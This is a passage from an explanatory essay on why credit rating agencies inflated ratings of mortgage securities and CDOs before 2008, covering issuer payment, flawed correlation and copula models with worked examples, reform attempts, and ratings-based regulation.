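The agencies' models gave different results, but the agencies adjusted those results and issued identical ratings. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche ten points larger than S&P's model did, S&P approved one about seven points larger than its own model allowed. When S&P's model allowed the larger tranche by the same margin, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5 points. Catering would produce this pattern, whereas if issuers had only been shopping among honest agencies, one agency's adjustments should not have depended on the other's model.

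After the market collapsed, S&P downgraded a CDO more severely than Moody's did if it had originally judged the pool riskier than Moody's had. This suggests that S&P actually believed its first assessment.

S&P also moved toward Moody's when its own model was more generous, which fits the theory less well because an agency seeking fees has no obvious reason to do that. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks usually designed their deals around Moody's model, so S&P was sometimes asked for less than it would have allowed, but they accept that they can't entirely rule out other explanations.

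Evidence on second ratings is more mixed. If issuers shop for ratings but each agency rates honestly, a security with two AAA ratings should do better than a security with one. Benmelech and Dlugosz found this pattern among the securities inside the CDOs they studied, where tranches with a single rating were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, particularly if the rating came from S&P. They called this suggestive evidence of shopping, but cautioned that most of the tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping may not have caused the collapse.

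Griffin and colleagues found the opposite for the CDOs themselves, using ratings up to June 2010, when much more of the damage had appeared. They counted formal notices that a CDO had breached the conditions in its prospectus. For CDOs rated by only one of the two big agencies, the odds of such a notice were about a third of those for CDOs rated by both. Only about 11% of the CDOs had a single rating, and they may have been unusual in other ways, so this doesn't show that a second rating made a deal more dangerous. But investors were clearly wrong to find a second rating reassuring. They accepted a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on AAA tranches with both ratings, which was worth roughly $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, or three times the cost of a rating.

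If large banks had more leverage over the agencies, their securities should have had more inflated ratings. Coffee cites a test of this by He, Qian and Strahan, who compared mortgage securities that large and small issuers sold between 2000 and 2006. By April 2009 the large issuers' securities had lost significantly more of their value, among both AAA and lower-rated tranches. Investors seem to have partly recognized the problem, since they had accepted lower yields from the large issuers before 2004 but demanded higher ones from then on.

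The evidence of Fitch's effect on ratings is harder to apply to mortgages. In *Reputation and Competition*, Becker and Milbourn (2008) studied company ratings as Fitch's share of the business rose from 20% in 2000 to 45% in 2006. Coffee reports that they found Moody's and S&P gave more investment-grade ratings where competition from Fitch was stronger. But he also says company ratings held up fairly well in the crisis. Although the study is good evidence that competition for issuers' business raises ratings, it is weak evidence that this competition raised them enough to cause a collapse.

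### Replies to the charge

The agencies denied that their fees had influenced their ratings. Deven Sharma, then S&P's president, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. He also said that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found no sign that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers, and that virtually nobody had foreseen what was happening in the housing market. Griffin and Tang (2009) conceded in a draft of their CDO study that the direct evidence of wrongdoing was mostly a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million that the SEC had examined. In the most famous one, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

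The defense was stronger in 2008 than it is now, because most of the statistical evidence came later and does not depend on anyone's emails. An agency can drift toward its customers' wishes without any analyst deciding to deceive. Ratings of commercial mortgage securities also weaken the claim of surprise. Coffee cites Stanton and Wallace's finding that the agencies let issuers shrink the protective layers beneath the AAA tranches of these securities too. The quality of the underlying loans had not generally declined, so the agencies can't blame a sudden deterioration in lending. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P, alleging that concern for market share and profits had led it to inflate ratings. S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015.

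Other defenders argue that issuer payment gives the public better information than the alternatives would. When the issuer pays, everyone can see the rating, rather than only the investors who subscribe. The issuer also gives its agency data that outsiders may not have. The arrangement is common, since auditors and law firms also take fees from the companies whose statements and securities they vouch for.

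Some research on corporate bonds counts against this. Griffin and colleagues cite one study that found issuer-paid ratings were less accurate and less timely, and another that found better ratings from Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors. A third found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings. Competition from Fitch, which issuers paid, made the established agencies' ratings worse. Whose business the agencies compete for may matter more than how many agencies there are.

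Investors are biased too. Coffee stresses that many fund managers want high ratings, because a high rating lets them hold a riskier bond with a better yield and protects them from blame if the bond fails. They also dislike downgrades of bonds they already own. Charging investors instead of issuers would replace one bias with another, probably a weaker one.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, challenges this view by treating the two years after June 2007 as a test of what happens when the fees disappear. Issuers sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage securities in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. S&P had no new subprime business to win with generous ratings, and accurate ratings would have helped its reputation. If fees were the whole problem, its ratings should have improved quickly.

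In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind the ABX indexes would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated a third of those 292 bonds investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, the UBS analysts predicted that 257 bonds would lose everything. All 257 eventually did, but S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade when UBS made that prediction. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. For decades, issuers had paid for ratings and regulations had required them, so S&P could make money without being good at judging credit, and its ability had deteriorated.

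Lucas had worked at both Moody's and UBS, and took part in the UBS research used as the yardstick. It is also easy to pick a good forecaster in hindsight. However, market prices supported the same conclusion. By April 2008, a buyer of insurance on the lowest-rated investment-grade bonds in the indexes had to pay 85% to 94% of the bonds' face value up front.

A better objection is that S&P could have had other reasons to hold back. Lucas considers whether banks would have punished quick downgrades by withdrawing other business, and argues convincingly that they had little power or reason to. But an agency that downgrades its own recent AAA ratings is also admitting a mistake and is likely to be sued, which would discourage downgrades whoever paid for the ratings. The comparison of S&P's departments also suggests that the people rating new deals disregarded useful warnings that existed inside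 the agency, which looks less like a lack of skill than Lucas allows. Still, the test shows that removing the fee does not by itself produce an accurate rating. Even on Lucas's account, issuer payment did harm, but it did so slowly and the harm would take years to undo.

### Attempts to change the payments

The first remedy came from New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, in 2008. Banks had been getting free previews of ratings from several agencies and then paying only the one they hired. Under an agreement with Cuomo, the three big agencies would charge for their initial reviews of mortgage securities whether or not they were hired. A strict agency could then earn a fee without relaxing its standards. According to Lucas, the plan failed because banks didn't ask for reviews from agencies they knew to be strict.

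Bolton and colleagues had also proposed upfront fees, but combined them with compulsory disclosure of every rating an agency produced. In the example above, investors would then see both the 70% and the 80%. Cuomo's agreement changed the fee, but a bank could still hide the rejected opinion from investors.

In 2009 the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 so that agencies the issuer had not hired could obtain the same data on a structured security as the one it had hired. The SEC hoped they would publish unsolicited and presumably tougher ratings. Lucas thinks the rule has probably produced none, because nobody pays for the work. The rule also bars analysts who work on a rating from negotiating its fee, and bars an agency from rating a security that it helped to design.

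Congress had meanwhile encouraged competition with a 2006 law that made it easier to become a recognized agency, one whose ratings US financial rules accept. There are now ten. Newcomers had no track record to offer issuers, and many offered higher ratings. Lucas cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* analysis of about 30,000 ratings, which found that the challengers tended to rate structured securities higher than the big three did. Occasionally one agency rated a bond junk while another rated it AAA.

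Other proposals would have tied an agency's pay to how its ratings turned out, either by holding the fee in escrow until the bond was repaid or by paying the agency in the securities it rated. Coffee finds these ideas logical but impractical. An agency can't wait decades for its income, and one paid in small amounts of thousands of securities would either sell them at once, which defeats the purpose, or be stuck with a portfolio it could hardly trade. Lucas would instead cap what an agency earns from issuers at the amount it earns by selling research to investors. Issuers' fees were about 20 times research income in 2023, so the agencies would have to change a great deal to comply.

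The most ambitious remedy would have let issuers keep paying for ratings but not choose the agency, so that a strict agency would no longer lose work to a lenient one. In 2010 the Senate voted by a large majority for an amendment from Senator Al Franken to create a board under the SEC that would assign the first agency to rate each structured security. The board could use a lottery or a rota, and issuers could still buy further ratings.

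Coffee worried that agencies guaranteed work in this way would have little reason to do it well, and might behave "like civil servants or tenured academics". The board could reward accuracy instead, but a reliable record might take a decade to build, and new agencies wouldn't have one. Coffee preferred to have the board poll large investors and appoint the agency that most of them wanted. The agencies would then have to compete for investors' trust, although the issuer would still pay.

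The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required the SEC to study the proposal and allowed it to set up a board afterwards, but did not enact the proposal itself. In April 2011, Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the reforms the Senate subcommittee wanted might never happen. The SEC published its study in December 2012, and some observers expected little to come of it. When Lucas wrote in September 2023, random assignment was still only a proposal, and issuers still chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

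## The view that shared errors in the rating models were to blame

Even an agency with no interest in pleasing issuers would probably have badly misjudged in 2006 how many American homeowners would default. On this view, fees made the ratings somewhat worse, but the disaster came from methods that all the agencies had fitted to years of rising house prices. Two facts support this view. Prime mortgage securities from 2007 fell to junk about as often as subprime ones, and S&P kept misjudging subprime securities after the fees for rating new ones had disappeared.

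*Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010) is testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission by a statistician who joined Moody's in 2000 and helped run its CDO group until September 2005. Witt said that Moody's, like virtually the whole market, did not grasp the size of the housing bubble until 2007. People assumed that house prices would not fall far across the whole country because they had not done so since the Great Depression. Witt wrote some of the methods he defends, so he is not a neutral witness, but other evidence supports much of his account.

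### From home loans to an estimate of losses

To rate a mortgage security, Moody's analysts first used features of the loans, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, to estimate the average loss on the pool. The average alone can't determine a tranche's rating, because senior holders lose money only if losses turn out far above it. The analysts therefore modelled the range of possible losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Losses in this distribution can't be negative, and very large ones are rare but possible. *CDO rating methodology* (Fender and Kiff, 2004) mentions the lognormal method as Moody's choice for large pools of very similar assets.

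House prices strongly affect the average loss because they influence both how often borrowers default and how much the lender then loses. Suppose a borrower owes $180,000 on a $200,000 house. After two years of 4% annual growth, the house is worth about $216,000, so a borrower in trouble can sell it and repay the loan. Even if the lender forecloses, at a cost of a fifth of the sale price, it loses only about $7,000. If the price has instead fallen by 20%, to $160,000, a sale no longer covers the debt, and the lender loses $52,000 in a foreclosure.

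The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that house prices in Moody's 2003 mortgage model rose by about 4% a year on average across the simulated scenarios. Some of those scenarios could still have included falling prices, but the commission found that Moody's gave little weight to a sharp national fall.

Fitch's analysts described a similar weakness on a conference call in March 2007. Coval and colleagues quote an account of the call by Robert Rodriguez, the head of an investment firm that took part. The analysts said their model relied on credit scores and on house prices rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. When asked how highly rated the tranches harmed by a 2% fall could be, they said the harm might reach the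 AA or AAA tranches.

An invented example shows how an error about house prices can affect even the senior tranche of a deal. An analyst models a pool's losses as lognormal, with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. Losses then exceed about 16.5% only once in 1,000 cases, so a senior tranche protected against losses up to that level looks very safe. If the true mean is 8%, however, losses exceed 16.5% in more than 4% of cases, and if it is 12%, in about 19%. A national fall in house prices raises the mean for every pool at once, so an analyst who leaves this out of the model repeats the same error in every deal.

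### How CDO ratings inherited the error

The analysts who rated CDOs at Moody's started from their colleagues' mortgage ratings. As Witt explains, they looked up each bond's default probability in tables based on the long-run record of Moody's ratings. They gave a BBB bond about a 5% chance of default, whether it was safer or riskier than its rating implied. If the mortgage analysts had rated a bond too generously, the CDO analysts started with a default probability that was too low.

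They also had to judge how far the bonds would default together. Moody's had introduced a shortcut for this in 1996, the binomial expansion technique. The analyst replaced the real pool, which might contain 100 related bonds, with an imaginary pool of D bonds that default independently of each other, each with the same probability p. Moody's called D the diversity score. The chance that exactly j of the imaginary bonds default is

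P(j defaults) = C(D, j) × p<sup>j</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>D−j</sup>

where C(D, j) is the number of ways to choose j bonds from D.

Suppose a tranche loses money once the pool has lost more than 30%, p is 10%, and a bond in default pays nothing. If D is 20, each imaginary bond makes up 5% of the pool, so seven must default before the tranche loses money, and the chance of that is 0.24%. If D is 5, each bond makes up 20% of the pool, two defaults are enough, and the chance is 8.1%. The average loss on the pool is 10% in both cases.

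Choosing D amounts to choosing a default correlation. Suppose the pool holds n identical bonds and every pair has the default correlation ρ. The imaginary pool then has the same average loss and standard deviation as the real one if D = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). As the pool grows, D approaches 1/ρ, which is the rule of thumb Witt gives. In a large pool, a score of 20 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 5%, and a score of 5 to about 20%. The table gives the chance that losses exceed 30% for several combinations.

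| Diversity score (D) | Matching default correlation in a large pool | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 0.003% | 0.24% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.10% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 16.5% |

Errors in the two inputs compound each other. An analyst who sets both the default probability and the correlation at 5%, when the true figures are 15% and 20%, understates the tranche's risk by a factor of nearly 5,000.

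Moody's had little evidence for its correlations. When it set out explicit assumptions for CDOs of asset-backed securities in September 2000, very few such securities had ever defaulted, and it acknowledged relying on prior views about how the different kinds of asset were related. Witt calls the figures educated guesses. By his reconstruction, in 2004 and 2005 Moody's used a default correlation of 14% for two subprime bonds, but only 3% for a subprime bond and a prime one. At those correlations, a very large pool of subprime bonds would have a diversity score of about 7, and replacing half of them with prime bonds would raise the score to nearly 12. This extra diversity largely disappeared in the crash, when prime and subprime securities failed together.

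### The Gaussian copula

The binomial method became less suitable as CDOs filled up with mortgage bonds. Early CDOs of asset-backed securities had also held claims on aircraft leases, mutual fund fees and loans for manufactured homes. Several of these did badly after 2001, and Witt says buyers responded by concentrating on mortgages. Housing looked safe partly because its losses had not yet come. Among CDOs built from lower-rated securities, the average diversity score at Moody's fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. Witt thought so few independent bonds had become a poor substitute for a hundred or more closely related ones.

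Moody's, like the other agencies, turned to the Gaussian copula. This method gives each bond a hidden score, which depends partly on a factor common to all the bonds and partly on the bond's own luck. A bond defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, and the analyst sets the cutoff so that each bond defaults with the right overall probability. In the simplest version, the score of bond i is

X<sub>i</sub> = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z<sub>i</sub>

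where M is the common factor, Z<sub>i</sub> is the bond's own luck, and both follow a standard bell curve. Here ρ is the correlation between two bonds' scores, which is a different quantity from the default correlation. If each bond has a 5% chance of default and M comes out two standard deviations below its average, about 10% of the bonds default when ρ is 4%, and about 20% when ρ is 20%.

The formula can represent a national housing slump as a very low value of M. Moody's could have accounted for one by choosing a high enough ρ and high enough default probabilities. In June 2005, for bonds from deals a year apart, it set ρ at 27% between two subprime bonds and 4% between a subprime bond and a prime one. Witt admits that these figures should have been higher, but adds that a large increase would have been hard to justify from the data available.

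Sources differ on when Moody's adopted the copula and for which deals. Benmelech and Dlugosz date the change to 2004 and include CDOs of mortgage securities. Fender and Kiff, writing in November 2004, report that Moody's used its simulation tool, CDOROM, for synthetic CDOs with fixed contents, which take on risk by selling insurance against defaults instead of buying bonds. They report that Moody's kept the binomial method for CDOs that owned bonds or whose managers could trade. Witt writes that Moody's adopted the copula for mortgage CDOs in June 2005.

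Xie and Witt (2005), in *Moody's Modeling Approach to Rating Structured Finance Cash Flow CDO Transactions*, describe a further variation for CDOs that owned bonds. Moody's would use a "correlated binomial" method and choose its correlation so that the results matched those from CDOROM. The accounts are mostly consistent if Moody's used the copula first for synthetic deals and then, from 2005, indirectly for the rest. By 2006, when Moody's was rating the CDOs that did worst, its results depended on the copula directly or indirectly.

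People also disagree about whether the new copula method was more lenient than the binomial method. Benmelech and Dlugosz quote Arturo Cifuentes, who helped develop the binomial method. His rough calculation suggested that the new assumptions were more relaxed, though he called it inconclusive. Witt feared that the copula would lower standards for CDOs of highly rated bonds, because a bell curve makes extreme outcomes rare. But for a sample CDO of lower-rated bonds, with 21% of the pool beneath the top tranche, he calculated an expected loss of 0.0113% under the copula and 0.0050% under the binomial method. The copula was stricter in that case, and CDOs of lower-rated bonds performed worst, which suggests that the formula was less harmful than analysts' inputs.

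### How a small error became a large one

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each to show how errors grow when an issuer repackages tranches. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would pay half its face value if it did. That made each bond BB+, just below investment grade. The default correlation was 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools.

Each pool had a junior tranche that took the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche that took losses between 6% and 12%, and a senior tranche that took losses above 12%. The middle tranche was rated BBB- and the senior tranche AAA. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO and divided it at the same points. Its middle and senior tranches, 94% of the CDO, both qualified for AAA.

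They then changed one input at a time and rated everything again.

| Tranche | Original rating | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle tranche of a bond pool | BBB- | B+ | CCC | BB- | B+ |
| Senior tranche of a bond pool | AAA | AAA | A+ | A+ | BBB- |
| Middle tranche of the CDO | AAA | BBB- | Below the scale | B+ | C |
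| Senior tranche of the CDO | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Raising the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% would lower their own rating only from BB+ to BB-, but it would lower the CDO's middle tranche from AAA to BBB-. At 10%, the tranche would lose half its expected payoff and drop off the rating scale.

The senior tranches of the original pools are much sturdier. When the default probability doubles to 10%, their rating falls to A+, but their expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. In practice, too, top-rated mortgage tranches lost much less than top-rated CDO tranches.

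The CDO's senior tranche also holds up well in the table, although it drops to B- if the default probability reaches 12.5%. Its strength depends on the 40 pools being independent, which American mortgage pools were not. If all 40 had moved together, their middle tranches would have failed at the same time. Each middle tranche has about a 2% chance of default on the original inputs, so the CDO's senior tranche would have had nearly the same chance and deserved a rating close to BBB-.

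The rise from 5% to 7.5% that Coval and colleagues call "slight" is a 50% increase in defaults, but it was small compared with analysts' uncertainty about subprime lending. Subprime lending had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans were too recent to have a long record. The ratings also required great precision. In the Fitch data that Coval and colleagues used, the ten investment-grade ratings cover annual default rates of only 0.02% to 0.75%.

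Coval and colleagues also argue that even accurately rated senior tranches, which might fail very rarely, would tend to fail together in a severe slump. A large pool evens out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so the remaining risk comes mostly from the economy as a whole. A credit rating measures how likely or how large a loss is, but not whether it will coincide with other losses. The failure of so many AAA securities at once therefore does not prove that the agencies made the same mistake. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that losses were far higher than the ratings implied, and that the known model inputs left out the event that caused them.

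### What the agencies had in common

When many decisions rest on the same method, sometimes called model monoculture, one error can affect them all. The term only partly fits the agencies. Coval and colleagues note that all three agencies' standard CDO tools used versions of the copula. But Moody's used its tool to estimate expected losses, while S&P estimated the chance of default. Griffin and colleagues found that the two agencies also fed very different estimates of default correlation into their models. When rating CDOs of company debt, S&P assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which analysts at the bank Wachovia called "outdated and implausible".

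The mortgage models differed too. Witt recalls that S&P did not update its interest rate assumptions when rates began to rise in 2004, which made its ratings of the riskier mortgage tranches higher than Moody's until the middle of 2005. An error of this kind need not spread to other agencies. In May 2008, Moody's admitted that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities, but competitors with their own software had no reason to make the same mistake.

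The published ratings, by contrast, were nearly identical. Benmelech and Dlugosz found correlations of 0.962 to 0.983 between different agencies' ratings of the securities inside the CDOs they studied. We can learn little about the models from this, because issuers designed tranches to reach a particular rating, and agencies adjusted their results to match each other.

The agencies based their estimates on the same evidence. They had a short record of subprime loans, few defaults among structured securities, and no modern experience of a large national fall in house prices. Two agencies could estimate different correlations from this record and still both fail to account for such a fall. Their disagreements then offered little protection, because both estimates were too low.

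As a rough guide, the formula for the diversity score D equates three assessors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with 1.5 independent assessors. If the correlation is 0.9, they are equivalent to 1.07. Nobody has measured this correlation for the rating agencies. It was presumably low for errors such as software bugs, and close to 1 for errors in judging the chance that house prices would fall everywhere.

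Witt argues that investors made the same mistake. The extra yield they demanded on Aaa tranches of mortgage CDOs fell from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 in June 2005, and it did not rise above 0.4 until March 2007. He asks why investors would have accepted less and less for the risk if the models had been obviously too lenient. But many of these investors had left the analysis to the agencies, so their confidence may have come from the agencies rather than from a separate judgment of the risk.

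Publishing a model can also make its errors worse. Moody's put its CDO methods on its website, and Witt acknowledges that issuers who know a method will design their deals to suit it. If a method understates the risk of some kind of bond, issuers have a reason to buy more of it, so the pools that reach the agency will contain more of those bonds than a random selection would. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that rating models influenced which securities banks created, and because CDOs were built so similarly, a mistake in a model would affect many of them. Witt still prefers open methods, because outsiders can suggest improvements and notice when an agency departs from its own rules. But most investors missed the problem even though they could read Moody's method.

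### Whether the agencies could have known better

Specialists warned about the models well before the crash, and they did not need to predict a housing crash to see that the ratings were fragile. In 2003, Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai wrote, in a passage that Benmelech and Dlugosz quote, that the usual approaches ignored the link between economic shocks and each borrower's chance of default. They suspected that model error explained more of the apparent profit from CDOs than investors would like to admit. In 2004, Fender and Kiff showed how strongly the ratings of senior tranches depended on correlation assumptions.

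Moody's had put little effort into finding such problems. While Witt was a manager, the number of CDOs was growing by about 50% a year, and his group had no independent research staff. He once tried to hire an experienced quantitative analyst, but his boss refused to pay an extra $20,000, and the analyst went to an insurance company. Investment banks often hired away the group's best people. Witt did not believe at the time that the ratings were wrong, but he thought Moody's was spending far too little on getting them right, in a business with very large profit margins.

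This makes the errors look less innocent and harder to separate from the fees, since an agency could lose business by adopting a better model. Witt recalls that when Moody's tightened its standards for commercial mortgage securities at the start of the crisis, its market share fell from about 75% to 25%. The managers accepted the loss, which counts in their favor. But they could point to trouble already visible in the market, and Witt says it was difficult to change a method on the basis of worries about the future.

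The rating agencies could have used a better method without foreseeing the crash. Coval and colleagues recommend a Bayesian approach, which treats the default probability itself as uncertain. In the earlier example with D at 20, a default probability of 10% gave the tranche a 0.24% chance of loss. Suppose instead that the analyst thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which still averages 10%. The tranche's chance of loss is 0.003% in the first case and 2.2% in the second, so its overall chance of loss is about 1.1%, more than four times as high as before.

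Uncertainty about a default rate that all the bonds share has the same effect as correlation between them, because a rate that turns out to be high is high for every bond. In the appendix to their paper, Benmelech and Dlugosz show that this uncertainty, which adding more bonds doesn't reduce, accounts for practically all of the remaining risk in a very large pool.

A simpler check is to change the inputs and see how far the rating moves, as Coval and colleagues did. *Model risk in CLOs* (2020), a report by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, still stressed the importance of this analysis for CDOs made of company loans. Before 2008, an honest agency that relied on the usual models would probably have failed. An agency that took its own uncertainty seriously could have avoided much of the damage, but it would have approved far fewer AAA tranches, and issuers could have taken their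 deals to a competitor.

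## The view that the law made investors depend on ratings

If an agency's ratings stop being accurate, investors should stop trusting them, and issuers should then stop paying for them. The law professor Frank Partnoy and the economist Lawrence White argue that financial rules prevented this. Banks, brokers, insurers and funds needed highly rated bonds to satisfy their regulators, so an AAA rating was useful to them whether or not they believed it.

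Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, made this argument eight years before the crisis. He wanted to explain why the agencies had become more important since the mid-1970s even though, in his view, their ratings had become less informative, since they often downgraded a borrower only after its troubles were public. He argued that the agencies had begun to sell "regulatory licenses". A good rating entitled a bond's issuer and its buyers to better treatment under the rules, and they would pay for that even if the rating contained no new information.

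Partnoy illustrates this with an imaginary company that grades meat. As long as shoppers can ignore its grades, the company has to be accurate or lose its business. Then the government bans the sale of meat without a Grade A seal and approves a few companies to issue the seal. Sellers now have to buy the seal from one of them. Shoppers' opinion of an approved company matters much less, and the company can pass meat with filler in it as long as it keeps the government's approval.

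### How ratings entered the rules

American regulators wrote ratings into one rule after another for more than 70 years.

| Year | Rule | What a rating helped decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Bond valuation rule for national banks | Whether a bank could value a bond at cost or had to write it down |
| 1936 | Investment rule for national banks | Whether a bank could buy the bond at all |
| 1975 | SEC capital rule for brokers | How much of the bond's value counted toward the broker's capital |
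| 1984 | Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act | Whether investors could treat a private mortgage security much like a government-backed one |
| 1989 | Investment limits for savings institutions | Whether they could hold the bond |
| 1991 | SEC rule for money market funds | Whether a fund could hold a short-term debt |
| 2001 | Capital rule for banks' securitized assets | How much capital a bank needed to hold a tranche |

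The first two rules came from the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks. The 1936 rule barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals" to identify them. This excluded more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds. Bankers protested that the rule would lull banks into a false sense of security, and the Missouri Bankers Association said that the agencies' records did not justify giving them such power. The Comptroller replied that looking up a rating did not relieve a bank's directors of responsibility for its investments. But by 1938, according to a writer Partnoy quotes, a bond rated below BBB could almost never be sold to a bank.

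The SEC's 1975 rule required brokers to hold more capital against riskier bonds and used ratings to measure the risk. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, a category it created, and a letter published in 1976 made clear that these were Moody's, S&P and Fitch. White thinks the SEC feared that a bogus agency would otherwise sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, finds that the SEC's staff privately had serious doubts about the reliability of ratings and wanted to rely on market prices instead. The SEC adopted ratings anyway, and other regulators copied its list.

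Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Richard Sylla regards the SEC's decision as a minor detail in the agencies' growth. Marc Flandreau and Joanna Kinga Sławatyniec trace reliance on ratings to early twentieth-century court cases, in which judges accepted the use of ratings as a sign of sound business judgment. If they are right, investors had a legal reason to consult ratings before any regulator told them to.

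The 1984 act brought ratings into the mortgage market. Congress wanted more private money for housing, but state laws limited what institutions such as insurers and pension funds could buy. The act overrode many of these limits for mortgage securities that had one of the two highest ratings from at least one recognized agency.

The 1991 rule affected mortgages less directly. Money market funds, where people and companies keep spare cash, could buy only short-term debt with high ratings. According to White's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, published by the Mercatus Center, banks sponsored separate vehicles that borrowed short-term to buy CDO tranches. High ratings on the tranches led to high ratings on the vehicles' own debt, so the funds could buy it and cautious savers could end up financing CDOs.

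### What a high rating was worth to a bank

Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders do. Before the crisis, the basic requirement was 8% of an asset's value multiplied by a risk weight. The 2001 rule tied the weight of a securitized asset to its rating.

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 million |
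|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |

Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If the difference is 10 percentage points a year, an AAA rating instead of a BBB on a $100 million holding saves the bank $640,000 a year, which is more than the one-time fee for rating a large CDO.

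The rule also rewarded repackaging. A bank that held $100 million of BBB mortgage tranches needed $8 million of capital. If an issuer turned those tranches into a CDO and got AAA ratings on 80% of it, banks could hold the AAA part with $1.28 million of capital, and hedge funds, which had no such requirement, could buy the rest. Banks would then hold less than a sixth of the capital against most of the same mortgage risk.

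Even for ordinary home loans, banks needed less capital to hold AAA securities made from similar loans than to hold the loans themselves. The loans had a 50% risk weight, so $100 million of them required $4 million of capital, while $100 million of the securities required $1.6 million.

Banks had to hold the same capital against every AAA tranche, so a bank that wanted more income had a reason to choose the tranches with the highest yields. These were often the riskiest, with more risk than their rating implied. The rule did not force banks to buy mortgage securities, and they could own US government bonds without holding any capital against them.

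This helps explain why ratings-based rules did little comparable damage for most of the 70 years after 1931. The 2001 rule increased the reward for designing tranches to reach a high rating just as CDOs of mortgage securities were becoming common.

Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, extended the use of ratings and allowed larger cuts in required capital. For some banks, the safest AAA tranches had a risk weight of 7%, which required $560,000 of capital for every $100 million held. But European banks began to apply Basel II only in 2007 and 2008, and American banks did so later still. So although banks could prepare for it, Basel II probably explains much less of the boom than the American rules do.

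### Why demand can survive inaccurate ratings

Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model an agency that issuers pay and that decides how much effort to put into identifying good securities. They find that having issuers pay can work without ratings-based rules, because investors then pay more for a security only if the rating is informative. But if the rules give highly rated securities a large enough advantage, the agency does better by giving high ratings without investigating.

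A simplified example shows why. Suppose 100 issuers each want to sell a bond for at least $100. Sixty bonds are good and worth $101 to investors, and 40 are bad and worth $98. The agency can check each bond for 20 cents and charge issuers everything they gain from a rating. If it checks all the bonds and gives AAA only to the 60 good ones, it collects $60 in fees and spends $20 on checking, for a profit of $40. If it gives AAA to all 100 without checking, investors know that the average bond is worth only $99.80, so they won't pay $100 and the agency earns nothing.

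Now suppose that regulated investors will pay extra for any AAA bond because it reduces the capital they need.

| Extra value of AAA status, per bond | Agency's profit if it checks | Agency's profit if it rates everything AAA |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $0 |
| $1 | $100 | $80 |
| $2 | $160 | $180 |

Once the extra value passes $1.50 per bond, the agency no longer earns more by checking honestly. That much extra value is plausible: on the assumptions used above for the 2001 rule, an AAA rating instead of BBB saves a bank 64 cents a year per $100, or about $1.90 over three years. If the bonds are harder to judge and checking costs 40 cents each, the agency stops checking once the extra value passes $1. The rules should therefore do the most damage to ratings of complicated securities such as CDOs.

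Investors in this example know that the rating is uninformative and pay for it anyway, so the argument doesn't fully explain the crisis. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost huge sums on top-rated CDO tranches that they had kept. If their managers had seen the AAA ratings only as permits, they would presumably have held fewer of these tranches. White himself gives two reasons for the demand: the legal force of the ratings and the trust that the agencies had earned by rating corporate and government bonds.

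The legal explanation suggests another reason investors paid slightly more for CDO tranches with two AAA ratings. Several rules and many investment policies required two ratings, so investors may have paid more partly because these tranches met that requirement.

### What recognition did for the agencies

An agency without recognition could publish ratings, but regulated investors couldn't use them to satisfy the rules. Competition Policy International describes the investors who had to use recognized ratings as a growing "mandated audience". The SEC recognized only four more agencies in the 25 years after 1975, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three. The SEC had never published its criteria for recognition before Congress intervened in 2006. Before the crisis, ten of about 150 rating agencies were recognized.

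Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan used the SEC's recognition of a fourth agency in February 2003, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), to measure what recognition was worth. DBRS had already been rating many companies' bonds, so investors knew its opinions before the decision. Recognition changed how they could use those opinions under the rules.

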